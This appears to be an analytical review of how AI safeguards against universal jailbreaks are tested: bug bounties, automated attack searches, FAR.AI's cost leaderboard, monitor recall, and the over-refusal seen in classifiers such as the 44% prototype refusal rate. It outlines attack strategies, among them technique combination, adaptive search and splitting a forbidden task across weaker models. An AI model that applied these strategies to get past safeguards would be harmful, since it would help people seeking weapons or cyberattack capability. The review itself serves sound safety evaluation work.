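The choice of questions strongly affected this result. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four answered the hardest. A universal jailbreak had to answer every question, so an attack could fail to qualify because of one or two hard questions even if it worked on the rest. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is reasonable, particularly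 for an attacker who needs only those answers. Sharma and colleagues did publish the partial successes, so readers can apply a looser standard.

One report at first seemed to answer all ten, but only because a fault in the deployment let up to 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a universal jailbreak, because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the fault would have been just as useful to a criminal.

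The more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Any safeguard can be made very robust by refusing enough requests, and no company could sell a model that refused nearly half of what its customers asked. The programme showed that classifiers could withstand a large group of motivated people with an impractically high refusal rate, but left open whether a usable version could do the same.

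### How to count hours nobody recorded

Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' hours from usage logs because no one had recorded them directly. They divided time into equal intervals, counted those in which a participant sent at least one query, and multiplied the count by the interval length.

The estimated hours depend on the interval length. For example, if a tester sends queries steadily from 9:00 to 9:20, thinks for 40 minutes, and sends one more at 10:00, five five-minute intervals contain queries, which count as 25 minutes of work. With half-hour intervals, two contain queries, which count as a full hour. Sharma and colleagues surveyed 69 participants about their hours and chose the interval length that best matched the replies. Using that length, they estimated a total of 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant.

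The estimate of total hours is rough, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers resampled the survey replies many times to see how much the total varied, then checked the resulting ranges against participants whose replies they had set aside. The usual 90% range was far too narrow, so they had to use almost the whole spread of resampled totals to be right nine times in ten. The programme's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of the interval, which is the cautious choice.

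Even the low end of the estimate may be too high if participants overstated their hours. They received $50 for answering the survey and knew that the payment didn't depend on the hours they reported, which removes one motive for exaggerating, but they may still have overestimated by mistake. Excluding likely automated queries, those that arrived faster than a person could plausibly send them, changed the total by less than 150 hours.

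### A public demonstration with a different result

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, 339 people took part, and they held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

One of the four had a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline, because the attack needed parts of an answer entered by hand and substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

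The demonstration probably used different classifiers from the earlier programme. By then, Anthropic had an improved version, trained specifically on chemical weapons, that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The demonstration was also about chemical weapons, so it most likely used this version or a similar one. A classifier that blocks far less harmless traffic has a smaller margin for catching attacks.

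The demonstration was also easier to attack than a system in normal use. Participants could send an answer to an automated grader and quickly learn whether it passed, while someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have patched weaknesses as they appeared and investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers.

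Chance may also account for some of the difference. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. Counting the borderline case as a second success reduces this to 8%. The two results therefore conflict less than they appear to, even before allowing for the different conditions.

The timing of the successes suggests that short tests can mislead. If the demonstration had closed after five days, Anthropic could have reported that hundreds of people had tried and failed. The four who succeeded may have needed the extra days to learn how the classifiers behaved. Some of them may also have started serious work late, because Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day.

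### Constitutional Classifiers++

Participants in further bounties found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's older design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) compares this design with three newer ones. The main change was an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the question, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. To reduce computation, the next version screened every exchange with a lighter classifier and passed suspicious ones to a better classifier. The final version instead did the first screening by reading the model's internal activity.

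Participants tried to get these systems to answer eight CBRN questions. An answer again passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues counted any attack that passed more than five questions as a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
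|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 at half detail | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 at half detail | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None at similar detail | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None at half detail | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is very little evidence. If it had been as weak as the two-stage version, testers would have found one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries nearly half the time. The three newer systems combined had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older design, which is better evidence of progress.

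Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, let participants practise on the old ones with their rubrics, and shifted more of the prize money towards universal attacks. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, but the new questions may have been harder, so the results are not strictly comparable with those for the first two systems.

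Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, counted in five-minute intervals. That total includes the time of everyone whose attempts failed. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to discover. Only the 30-hour figure is comparable to the six hours UK AISI's experts needed to develop an attack on GPT-5.5, because both measure the time spent on a single successful attack.

The improvement in refusals is easier to believe. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final classifiers on real traffic, and they flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any queries they were right to flag, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower. Chemists and biologists are presumably flagged more often than the average user, because their questions resemble the forbidden ones.

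The best evidence that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks is a footnote about the two-stage version. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version using automated tools and substantial effort, while bounty participants had made 569,000 queries without producing a fully universal attack. The paper thanks UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but gives no corresponding expert result for the final one.

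### Who pays for universal jailbreaks

Most bounties with large prizes are for biology. OpenAI's first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes and also required that the prompt not set off moderation. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the questions to five and applied only to the model in Codex Desktop. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the top prize.

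Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). Its current terms raise the maximum to $35,000, cover only biological questions, and give participants free access to the latest model with its live classifiers (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic, 2026).

| Bounty | Top prize | Entry | Dates | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
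| ChatGPT Agent, biology and chemistry | $25,000 | Vetted, with a non-disclosure agreement | Testing from 29 July 2025 | None |
| GPT-5, biology and chemistry | $25,000 | Vetted, with a non-disclosure agreement | Testing from 16 September 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.5, biology | $25,000, later $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | 23 April to 27 July 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.6 and later, biology | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | From July 2026, no end date | None |
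| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CBRN | $25,000 | By invitation | Until 18 May 2025 | Probably within *Constitutional Classifiers++* |
| Anthropic's permanent programme, biology | $35,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | No end date | None separately |
| Claude Fable 5, cyber | None stated | Reports through HackerOne | From July 2026 | None |

Some of the results that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports for the older design probably came from the May 2025 bounty, because that design guarded the same model. If so, it took eight months for the public to learn that participants had found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI did not report whether anyone won any of its four bounties, and non-disclosure agreements prevent participants from saying. Its decision to double the prize doesn't settle the question, since a company might do that because nobody had won, or because somebody had and it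 wanted more reports.

Bounties for cyber jailbreaks are newer and less clearly defined. When Anthropic returned its Fable 5 model to general use in July 2026, it opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks, as it had told Quartz it would. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) calls this a big change in the importance of jailbreaks and contrasts it with ChatGPT's bug bounty, which still doesn't accept them. Neither account mentions a prize, a fixed set of tasks or a closing date. The programme works more like a reporting channel than a test, and a lack of reports would be weak evidence of how hard anyone had tried.

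Anthropic also ran a bounty on Fable 5 before launch. HEAL Security reports the company's claim that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but doesn't give the questions or the number of participants. The hours alone are hard to interpret, because 1,000 hours could be ten specialists working for two and a half weeks or 500 people giving up after two hours each.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which started in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), the program pays for related failures, such as text that hijacks an agent at least half the time, and OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns for jailbreaks. Both examples OpenAI gives of those campaigns concern biological risks.

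### What the prize money buys

Bounties are cheap. Excluding survey payments, Anthropic's 2024 programme paid about $92,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of testing, or roughly $20 an hour. The testers included academics, professional red-teamers, full-time bounty hunters and motivated newcomers, and they tried a much wider range of approaches than a single team would.

The size of the bounty also affects who stays. If a skilled attacker expects to need 100 hours for a 5% chance of winning $25,000, the expected pay is $12.50 an hour. Even a $50,000 bounty raises that to only $25. Many of the best people could earn more elsewhere, so those who persist are likely to be enthusiasts, people who badly overrate their chances, and people who already have a promising attack. More than half of Anthropic's invited participants never became active. The rest averaged 26 hours each, but probably a few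 worked for weeks and many left after an evening.

The sample of testers also leaves out the people the safeguard is meant to stop, because a developer shouldn't give forbidden questions to people it distrusts. Those people may differ from the testers in skill and patience.

Participants can also hold back what they find. Someone whose method works on several companies' models might wait for a better offer. Waiting would have paid off between 2024 and 2026, when Anthropic's maximum reward rose from $15,000 to $35,000. In the 2024 programme, an answer earned its reward if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had no financial reason to improve it further. Anthropic later made a sensible but small correction by adding a 5% bonus for each answer that reached three quarters.

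Criminals have different incentives from bounty participants, because a bounty pays only for the discovery, usually once, while a working jailbreak can be used or sold repeatedly. Open Measures, a firm that tracks online threats, found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, improve them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Bounty participants, by contrast, mostly compete for the same prize under agreements not to share what they learn.

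In another respect, the bounty is harder than the criminal's task, because testers must find a single method that answers all ten questions, while a criminal who wants help with one break-in only needs a method that works for that.

### From chemistry questions to long cyber tasks

The CBRN bounties used a chatbot and a fixed set of questions, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves other settings untested. Their rough model of longer projects multiplies the chances of success at each step, so a 60% chance per step gives about a 0.6% chance of completing ten steps. But their own results show that steps aren't equally hard, and a hacker who is refused at one step can often do that part by hand or with another model. A hacker with the necessary skills may only need to jailbreak the steps that take the most time.

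Feedback is a bigger difference. Anthropic reasonably argued that its chemistry demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good. In cybersecurity, attackers can often get similar feedback by running the code to see whether it works. A cyber bounty that gave participants quick feedback would therefore be fairly realistic, and Anthropic's reason for expecting real attacks to be harder mostly wouldn't apply.

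The same fact could make cyber bounties easier to mark. A developer could ask participants to make the guarded model break into a test system, then check whether it succeeded, instead of comparing an answer with a rubric. That would avoid the padding and keyword matching that spoiled the chemistry scores. It would cost more to run, and the contest would need rules to separate the model's work from the participant's, because a good hacker could complete the break-in alone.

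It is also harder to decide what belongs on the list of forbidden tasks. Fable 5's classifiers sort cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Anthropic intends to block requests for ransomware from all users. Writing exploits falls into a high-risk group that includes much of the daily work of security professionals, and Anthropic blocks exploit writing until the company can better identify trustworthy users. The classifiers also block much of the low-risk group as a safety margin. An attack that unlocks ten low-risk tasks would look universal in a simple count of tasks but might matter very little.

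The unguarded model is also a less suitable point of comparison here. Anthropic's draft severity scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. It gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, the jailbreak would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A rubric based on an unguarded model would give the jailbreak full marks in both cases.

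The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a scale that combines the two measures. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, and the maximum of three if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. It gets the maximum for scope if it works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without a redesign. This is much easier to achieve than ten questions out of ten, so more attacks would count as broad. The Forum calls the scale a work in progress and advises against relying on it yet.

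Bounties for cyber jailbreaks may need a different format. OpenAI's biology bounties ask for one prompt that works from a clean chat. A jailbreak for a long hacking task could instead be a procedure that an attacker keeps applying as the model works and adjusts after each refusal, which wouldn't qualify under those rules. A useful cyber bounty would give participants a task of a hundred or more steps, keep account bans in force, and pay according to how far the guarded model got.

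## Automated search, measured in computing time and dollars

Software can try far more attacks than bounty participants can, and its effort doesn't decline over time. In July 2026, OpenAI and FAR.AI published results from large automated searches. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against models from four companies and calculated the dollar cost of finding one that succeeded.

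### How the software searches

An automated search needs a supply of attacks, a target to try them on, and a grader (usually another model) to judge the answers. The methods differ mostly in where the next attack comes from.

The cheapest method uses software to draw a few known techniques from a library, combine them and send the result to the target. The target's reply doesn't affect the next draw. An optimisation-based search starts with one attack, makes small changes, and keeps those that bring the target closer to complying. With reinforcement learning, developers train a separate attacker model by rewarding it for successful attacks, so they pay much of the cost before they use it. Search at run time skips this training and gives an existing model more computing power to write attempts, read the replies and revise.

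Every automated search uses more computing as the number of attempts grows, because each attempt requires running the target model, the monitors around it and the grader. A developer runs these on its own chips and measures the total in GPU hours, while an outsider pays the developer's price for each request and measures it in dollars.

OpenAI also trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, through self-play to keep discovering new strategies. GPT-Red is currently best at prompt injection, an attack meant to make a model disregard higher-priority instructions, such as those of the company deploying it. OpenAI describes this work separately from its search for universal jailbreaks.

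### 700,000 GPU hours on GPT-5.6

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used optimisation, reinforcement learning and search at run time. It reports the effort in A100-equivalent hours, each being the work an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, does in an hour. For 700,000 hours of work, one A100 would need 80 years and a thousand would need 29 days. At a rental price of $1.50 per A100 per hour, the work would cost about $1 million, which a hostile state could afford but few academic groups could.

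A large budget doesn't prove that the search was thorough. One long hacking task takes hundreds of tool calls, so the same hours could cover millions of short attempts or far fewer long ones. OpenAI gives only the total hours, not when it found its best jailbreak. If that took 10,000 hours, an attacker with the same tools could have found it for about $15,000, although the 690,000 hours that followed would suggest there was little better to find. If the jailbreak came near the end, the search was probably still improving when OpenAI stopped.

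OpenAI tested its best jailbreak on CyberGym and reports four success rates. With no jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks. With the jailbreak in use and blocking turned off, it solved 83.0%. The difference between these two rates shows how much the jailbreak itself reduces the model's skill, and at 0.6 percentage points it may be noise.

A study from ETH Zurich found much larger losses, with jailbroken models losing up to 92% of their accuracy in mathematics, but later work at Anthropic found almost no loss in recent models. Gleave cites both in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview sponsored by Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's result agrees with the later work, so it would be unwise to count on a jailbreak making a capable model less useful to an attacker.

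When OpenAI turned the safeguards on, the success rate with the jailbreak fell 73 percentage points, to 10.0%. The jailbreak had barely affected the model's skill, so nearly all of the drop must have come from blocking. The safeguards therefore stopped about 88% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

That is a good result over a whole task, but the jailbreak may still have got past the safeguards at almost every step. If each of 200 tool calls had the same independent chance of being blocked, a chance of about 1% per call would be enough to reduce the success rate from 83% to 10%. Alternatively, the jailbreak may have worked reliably on a few kinds of task and failed on the rest, which would be worse because an attacker could learn which tasks worked and attempt only those.

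The last figure, 0%, is for the same jailbreak after OpenAI had added more mitigations, so it shows that OpenAI blocked an attack it already knew about. Even for that one attack, zero is an estimate. If the test had 100 tasks, a true success rate of up to 3% could still produce no successes. More importantly, the figure doesn't measure how hard it would be to find another jailbreak. To measure that, OpenAI would have to restart the search against the patched system and report the GPU hours it needed to find the next one.

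OpenAI did part of this for GPT-6 Astra. The company retested jailbreaks from earlier periods to make sure the new model resisted them, and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attackers to check its improvements.

Testing GPT-5.6 still required skilled people, despite the computing budget for automated search. OpenAI had to mitigate universal jailbreaks that UK AISI's experts reported, so these presumably included some that the automated search had missed. OpenAI gives no CyberGym score for UK AISI's jailbreaks, so it's impossible to say how much better they were than the one that scored 10%.

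### The same 1,500 attacks on four companies' models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's search, which used the cheapest method. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same techniques.

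All the attacks were static, meaning the target's replies never changed them. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods, such as the one UK AISI has published, because searching against a live target, though more powerful, costs much more.

The attacks targeted 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions with dangerous answers, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least four were tried on 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of these were tried on the full 72. An attack counted as universal if it then succeeded on three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

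| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The totals are higher than the number of separate weaknesses. The expert's attacks reused a small set of effective techniques, and 77% of them were universal on Grok 4.5. Many of the 448 must therefore be variations on the same few ideas, so fixing one weakness could stop many of them at once.

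The expert did best where random search did best. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A cheap random search therefore seems a good guide to where an expert will succeed, at least for models weak enough that random search succeeds at all. It can't show where an expert would start on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Biology was the exception among the weaker models. Random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had found ten biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3 but found none on Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3, or weaker, in the other four domains. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that companies began with biology and that their voluntary commitments focused on it. If that explains the difference, the developers of Grok and Gemini know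 how to harden a domain and have not yet done so for cyber.

The grading may also make the safeguards look stronger in biology than they are. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Timm and colleagues checked its scores against people's judgements of 600 answers. It wrongly counted only 2.3% of the harmless answers as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes of every attack, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and fail to count as universal. The errors can't be spread that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did count as universal. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the grader missed 11% of the successes.

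FAR.AI couldn't measure how often the grader overlooks a success on models from the two strongest developers, because the human labellers found no real successes to test it on. They checked 200 answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and rejected all of them after a second review. That result also supports the view that the models are hard to jailbreak with these techniques.

The biggest limitation of FAR.AI's cyber test is that it covered only chat. The models answered questions without tools, and nobody checked the answers for accuracy. A universal cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 is therefore an attack that got detailed, relevant answers to at least 54 of 72 questions. The test does not show whether the attack would keep working over hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI's CyberGym test is much closer to real misuse, but FAR.AI's has the advantage of using the same attacks on four companies' models.

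### What $58 and $14,200 mean

FAR.AI calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries attacks in random order until one succeeds:

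cost ≈ price per request × requests per attack × attacks tried × duplication factor

An attack that fails the first screening takes eight requests. If it passes, the attacker sends up to 103, which is enough to be reasonably confident that the attack works on more than three quarters of the domain. The duplication factor raises the number of requests needed when successful attacks are near copies of one another, because the attacker has fewer distinct weaknesses to hit.

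Cost estimates depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5, apparently by simple division. The estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success is $206, and it rises to $954 if the attacker skips the screening and gives every attack the full test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimates with and without screening are $581 and $6,200. The order of the models stays the same under every setting that FAR.AI tried, so the figures are useful for ranking models, but they could misstate the actual cost by a factor of ten or more.

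FAR.AI derived the $14,200 figure differently because it found no jailbreak and so could not divide the search's cost by the number found. Instead, it calculated how common universal jailbreaks could be if the search had a 5% chance of missing them all. At that rate, the search would find three on average, or 0.3% of a sample of 1,000. Finding one would then cost about $14,200 on average, or more if universal jailbreaks were rarer.

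The figure mainly reflects how much FAR.AI searched. If it had tried twice as many attacks and again found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled, even with the same safeguards. Biology on Grok 4.5 and cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol both have a figure of $14,200, but that doesn't show they are equally well protected.

An attacker could also succeed for less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, someone who spent only $1,420 would have almost a 10% chance of success. There would be 300,000 working jailbreaks among the 100 million combinations, and the random search could have missed them all by bad luck. The expert's 500 failures make such a high rate less likely, because on the weaker models the expert's attacks succeeded far more often than random ones.

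Skill lowers the cost of a jailbreak considerably. The expert's attacks were universal about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the cost fell in proportion, the requests for a jailbreak would cost about $5 on Grok and $11 on Gemini. The expert's pay would then be by far the largest expense.

FAR.AI's prices exclude the time skilled people spent building the toolkit and the cost of replacing any banned accounts. The first round of screening sent 60,000 harmful requests to each model, which a developer ought to notice. Watching for such high volumes would protect Grok 4.5 much less than models that are harder to jailbreak, because about one in 16 random attacks was universal on it, so an attacker could expect a success after about 640 requests. Gleave considers account bans weak at present because resellers supply new accounts cheaply.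 He suggests that developers require a minimum deposit to make each replacement more expensive.

### Why FAR.AI found nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI's experts succeeded in every round. Both results are credible because the tests differed in timing, access and method.

UK AISI's published rounds took place before the launch on 9 July. By the time FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, OpenAI had worked to mitigate the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, so some of them may no longer have been effective. But UK AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks, so the mitigations probably don't explain the whole difference.

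UK AISI's testers also had grey-box access, while FAR.AI used the ordinary paid interface, where it got an answer or didn't.

The most important difference is probably that UK AISI's testers could adapt. A person who sees that an attack almost worked will change it and try again, while FAR.AI's software moved on to the next combination. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that static attacks tend to stall against the most robust models. OpenAI could also prepare for FAR.AI's attacks, because most of the techniques were public. As Davies observes, attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve, so a library of known techniques will tend to lag behind the best-defended models.

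OpenAI's own campaign was automated like FAR.AI's but adaptive like UK AISI's. Before the last fixes, it had found a jailbreak with which the model solved 10% of CyberGym tasks. The three results are consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol being hard to break with known attacks and considerably easier to break with attacks developed against it.

The same thing had happened with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in the week of 29 June, although UK AISI had developed one in six hours that spring, before OpenAI's final updates. When the leaderboard shows no universal jailbreak for a model, that evidently doesn't predict that experts will fail to find one.

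Five days after the leaderboard appeared, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, wrote that developers' safeguards "are not robust". Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. UK AISI needed only hours, perhaps because it had greater access or because Gleave had a more demanding kind of jailbreak in mind.

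### FAR.AI's interests and later results

FAR.AI works for companies like the ones it ranks, and possibly for some of those companies. It lists pre-deployment testing and consulting for frontier developers as part of its operating model in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. Under its policy, *We are committed to transparency*, leadership must approve each engagement, and FAR.AI keeps the right to publish findings that aren't confidential. It also promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers, and to say when paid work has informed its research. FAR.AI doesn't say in its launch post for the leaderboard whether any of the four developers is a client.

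Outright favouritism seems unlikely to explain a result of 448 to zero, especially as FAR.AI published its method and sent all the companies the full findings before release. But earlier work could have affected the scores more innocently. FAR.AI had attacked Anthropic's classifiers before, and a developer that has received its reports has probably fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI's favourite techniques exploit. Those fixes would make the developer's safeguards better against these techniques and raise its leaderboard score, but the score would overstate how well the safeguards resist unfamiliar ones.

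A separate ranking by F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of the security company F5, gives some support to FAR.AI's order. Among the models F5 Labs added in August, Claude Fable 5 also ranked first and Grok 4.5 last on the company's own security score.

The results for Grok may already be out of date. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third with a security score of 93.31, up from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 in July. F5's score isn't a count of universal jailbreaks, so Grok 4.7 might still do badly on FAR.AI's test. But such a large increase suggests that the developer has put serious work into its safeguards, so a jailbreak for the newest Grok may no longer cost $58.

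### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. To meet it, a model's safeguards must ensure that no known or easily found version of the listed static attacks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

It is hard to say how robust a model should be, because that depends on who might attack it and what they want. FAR.AI argues that a minimum is much easier to set. If several developers already stop these attacks with publicly described defences, a competitor can too, so a model that fails is open to attacks that ordinary engineering would have stopped. Even a model that meets this minimum may be easy to break in other ways, as UK AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 shows.

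According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. A standard like FAR.AI's would fill that gap. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

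To reach the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including monitors for the model's reasoning and internal activity, and separate filters for requests and answers. With only one layer, Gleave would monitor the whole conversation and force the model to reason before it answers. In his experience, even a jailbroken model has difficulty reasoning without writing down the harmful thing it is about to do. He is more cautious about classifiers that use internal activity. They take little computing to run, but several that rely on the same activity may fail together.

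FAR.AI tests only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score under the standard. Gleave ran into a mild form of this problem when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented. The system treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. He argues that developers can accept that wide a safety margin in biology but not in cyber, where much of their revenue comes from people writing code that can look like an attacker's. A standard for cyber safeguards should therefore also limit how much legitimate work a model may refuse.

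Developers could also train their models on the listed techniques until the models pass, without making them much harder to attack in other ways. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks change, which should help if it does so often enough.

### When one model refuses, try another

In the title of its launch post, FAR.AI calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". An attacker refused by one model can take the same request to another. If all four models on the leaderboard can give the help the attacker wants, the cheapest jailbreak costs $58, on Grok 4.5, by FAR.AI's figures. That price would stay the same if Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 a hundred times harder to break, but it would rise to $278 if Grok's safeguards improved to the level of Gemini's.

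The argument is weaker when the models differ in ability. An attacker who needs to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems gains little from a jailbroken model that can't find them. Safeguards on the most capable model then delay such an attacker until a less well-guarded model catches up, which may not take long. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that other developers are three to six months behind OpenAI's agents, the systems that broke into Hugging Face in July.

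Attackers can also split a task between models, asking the strongest one for the parts that look harmless and a weaker one for the forbidden steps. The weaker model only has to be capable of those steps, so its poor safeguards can undo some of the protection on a much better model.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the most obvious alternative. FAR.AI tests every frontier open-weight release and, according to Gleave, has never needed more than a few hours to break one. It left these models off the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them, but has promised to add them. They are no longer far behind closed models in capability. In July, F5 Labs (2026) put the open-weight GLM-5.2 within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability, but gave it a security score of 46.58, about half that of the best closed model.

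Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Safeguards can also push defenders to open-weight models. He says investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to use one because the closed models refused to help with the analysis.

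## What developers measure themselves and print in system cards

Expert attacks and large automated searches are expensive and differ from one campaign to the next, so developers also run standard tests on every new model and publish the scores in its system card. OpenAI publishes several scores related to cyber misuse. It runs the same test on old and new models, but some of the tests put older models at a disadvantage, so the scores are less comparable than they appear. Each test also covers only part of the safeguards.

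### How much the monitor catches

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring system had a recall of 80.6% on a set of cyber cases, meaning it flagged that share of the harmful ones. Its recall in biology was 94.8%.

OpenAI deliberately made the test set difficult. It includes borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real use, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen in real use. The result therefore doesn't mean that one in five real cyberattacks gets past the monitor.

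Scores on a hard set of prompts can be far from rates in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both for harassment. On prompts that OpenAI built around the failures of existing models, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's harassment policy 17.8% of the time. OpenAI also replayed ordinary conversations with GPT-5.5 writing the last reply, and estimated that 0.056% of turns would break the same policy. The first figure is about 300 times the second, mainly because most people don't ask for harassing content. OpenAI prints no figure from ordinary traffic beside the monitor's recall.

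The monitor's recall on real attacks could be higher or lower than 80.6%. If nine in ten malicious users ask crudely and the monitor catches 99% of them, while the rest resemble the test set, recall would be about 97%. But a criminal with a universal jailbreak might get past the monitor nearly every time, and could do more damage than all the crude users combined. The test set also can't contain real abuse that nobody noticed, and its synthetic examples cover only what somebody at OpenAI thought of.

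OpenAI also reports recall separately for users' prompts (74.9%) and the model's output (79.8%). The overall figure of 80.6% is higher than both, so it presumably counts a case as caught if either check flagged it. If so, the prompt check added less than one percentage point, whereas the second check in biology added about five. The two cyber checks would together catch about 95% of cases if they missed cases independently, so they seem to miss mostly the same ones.

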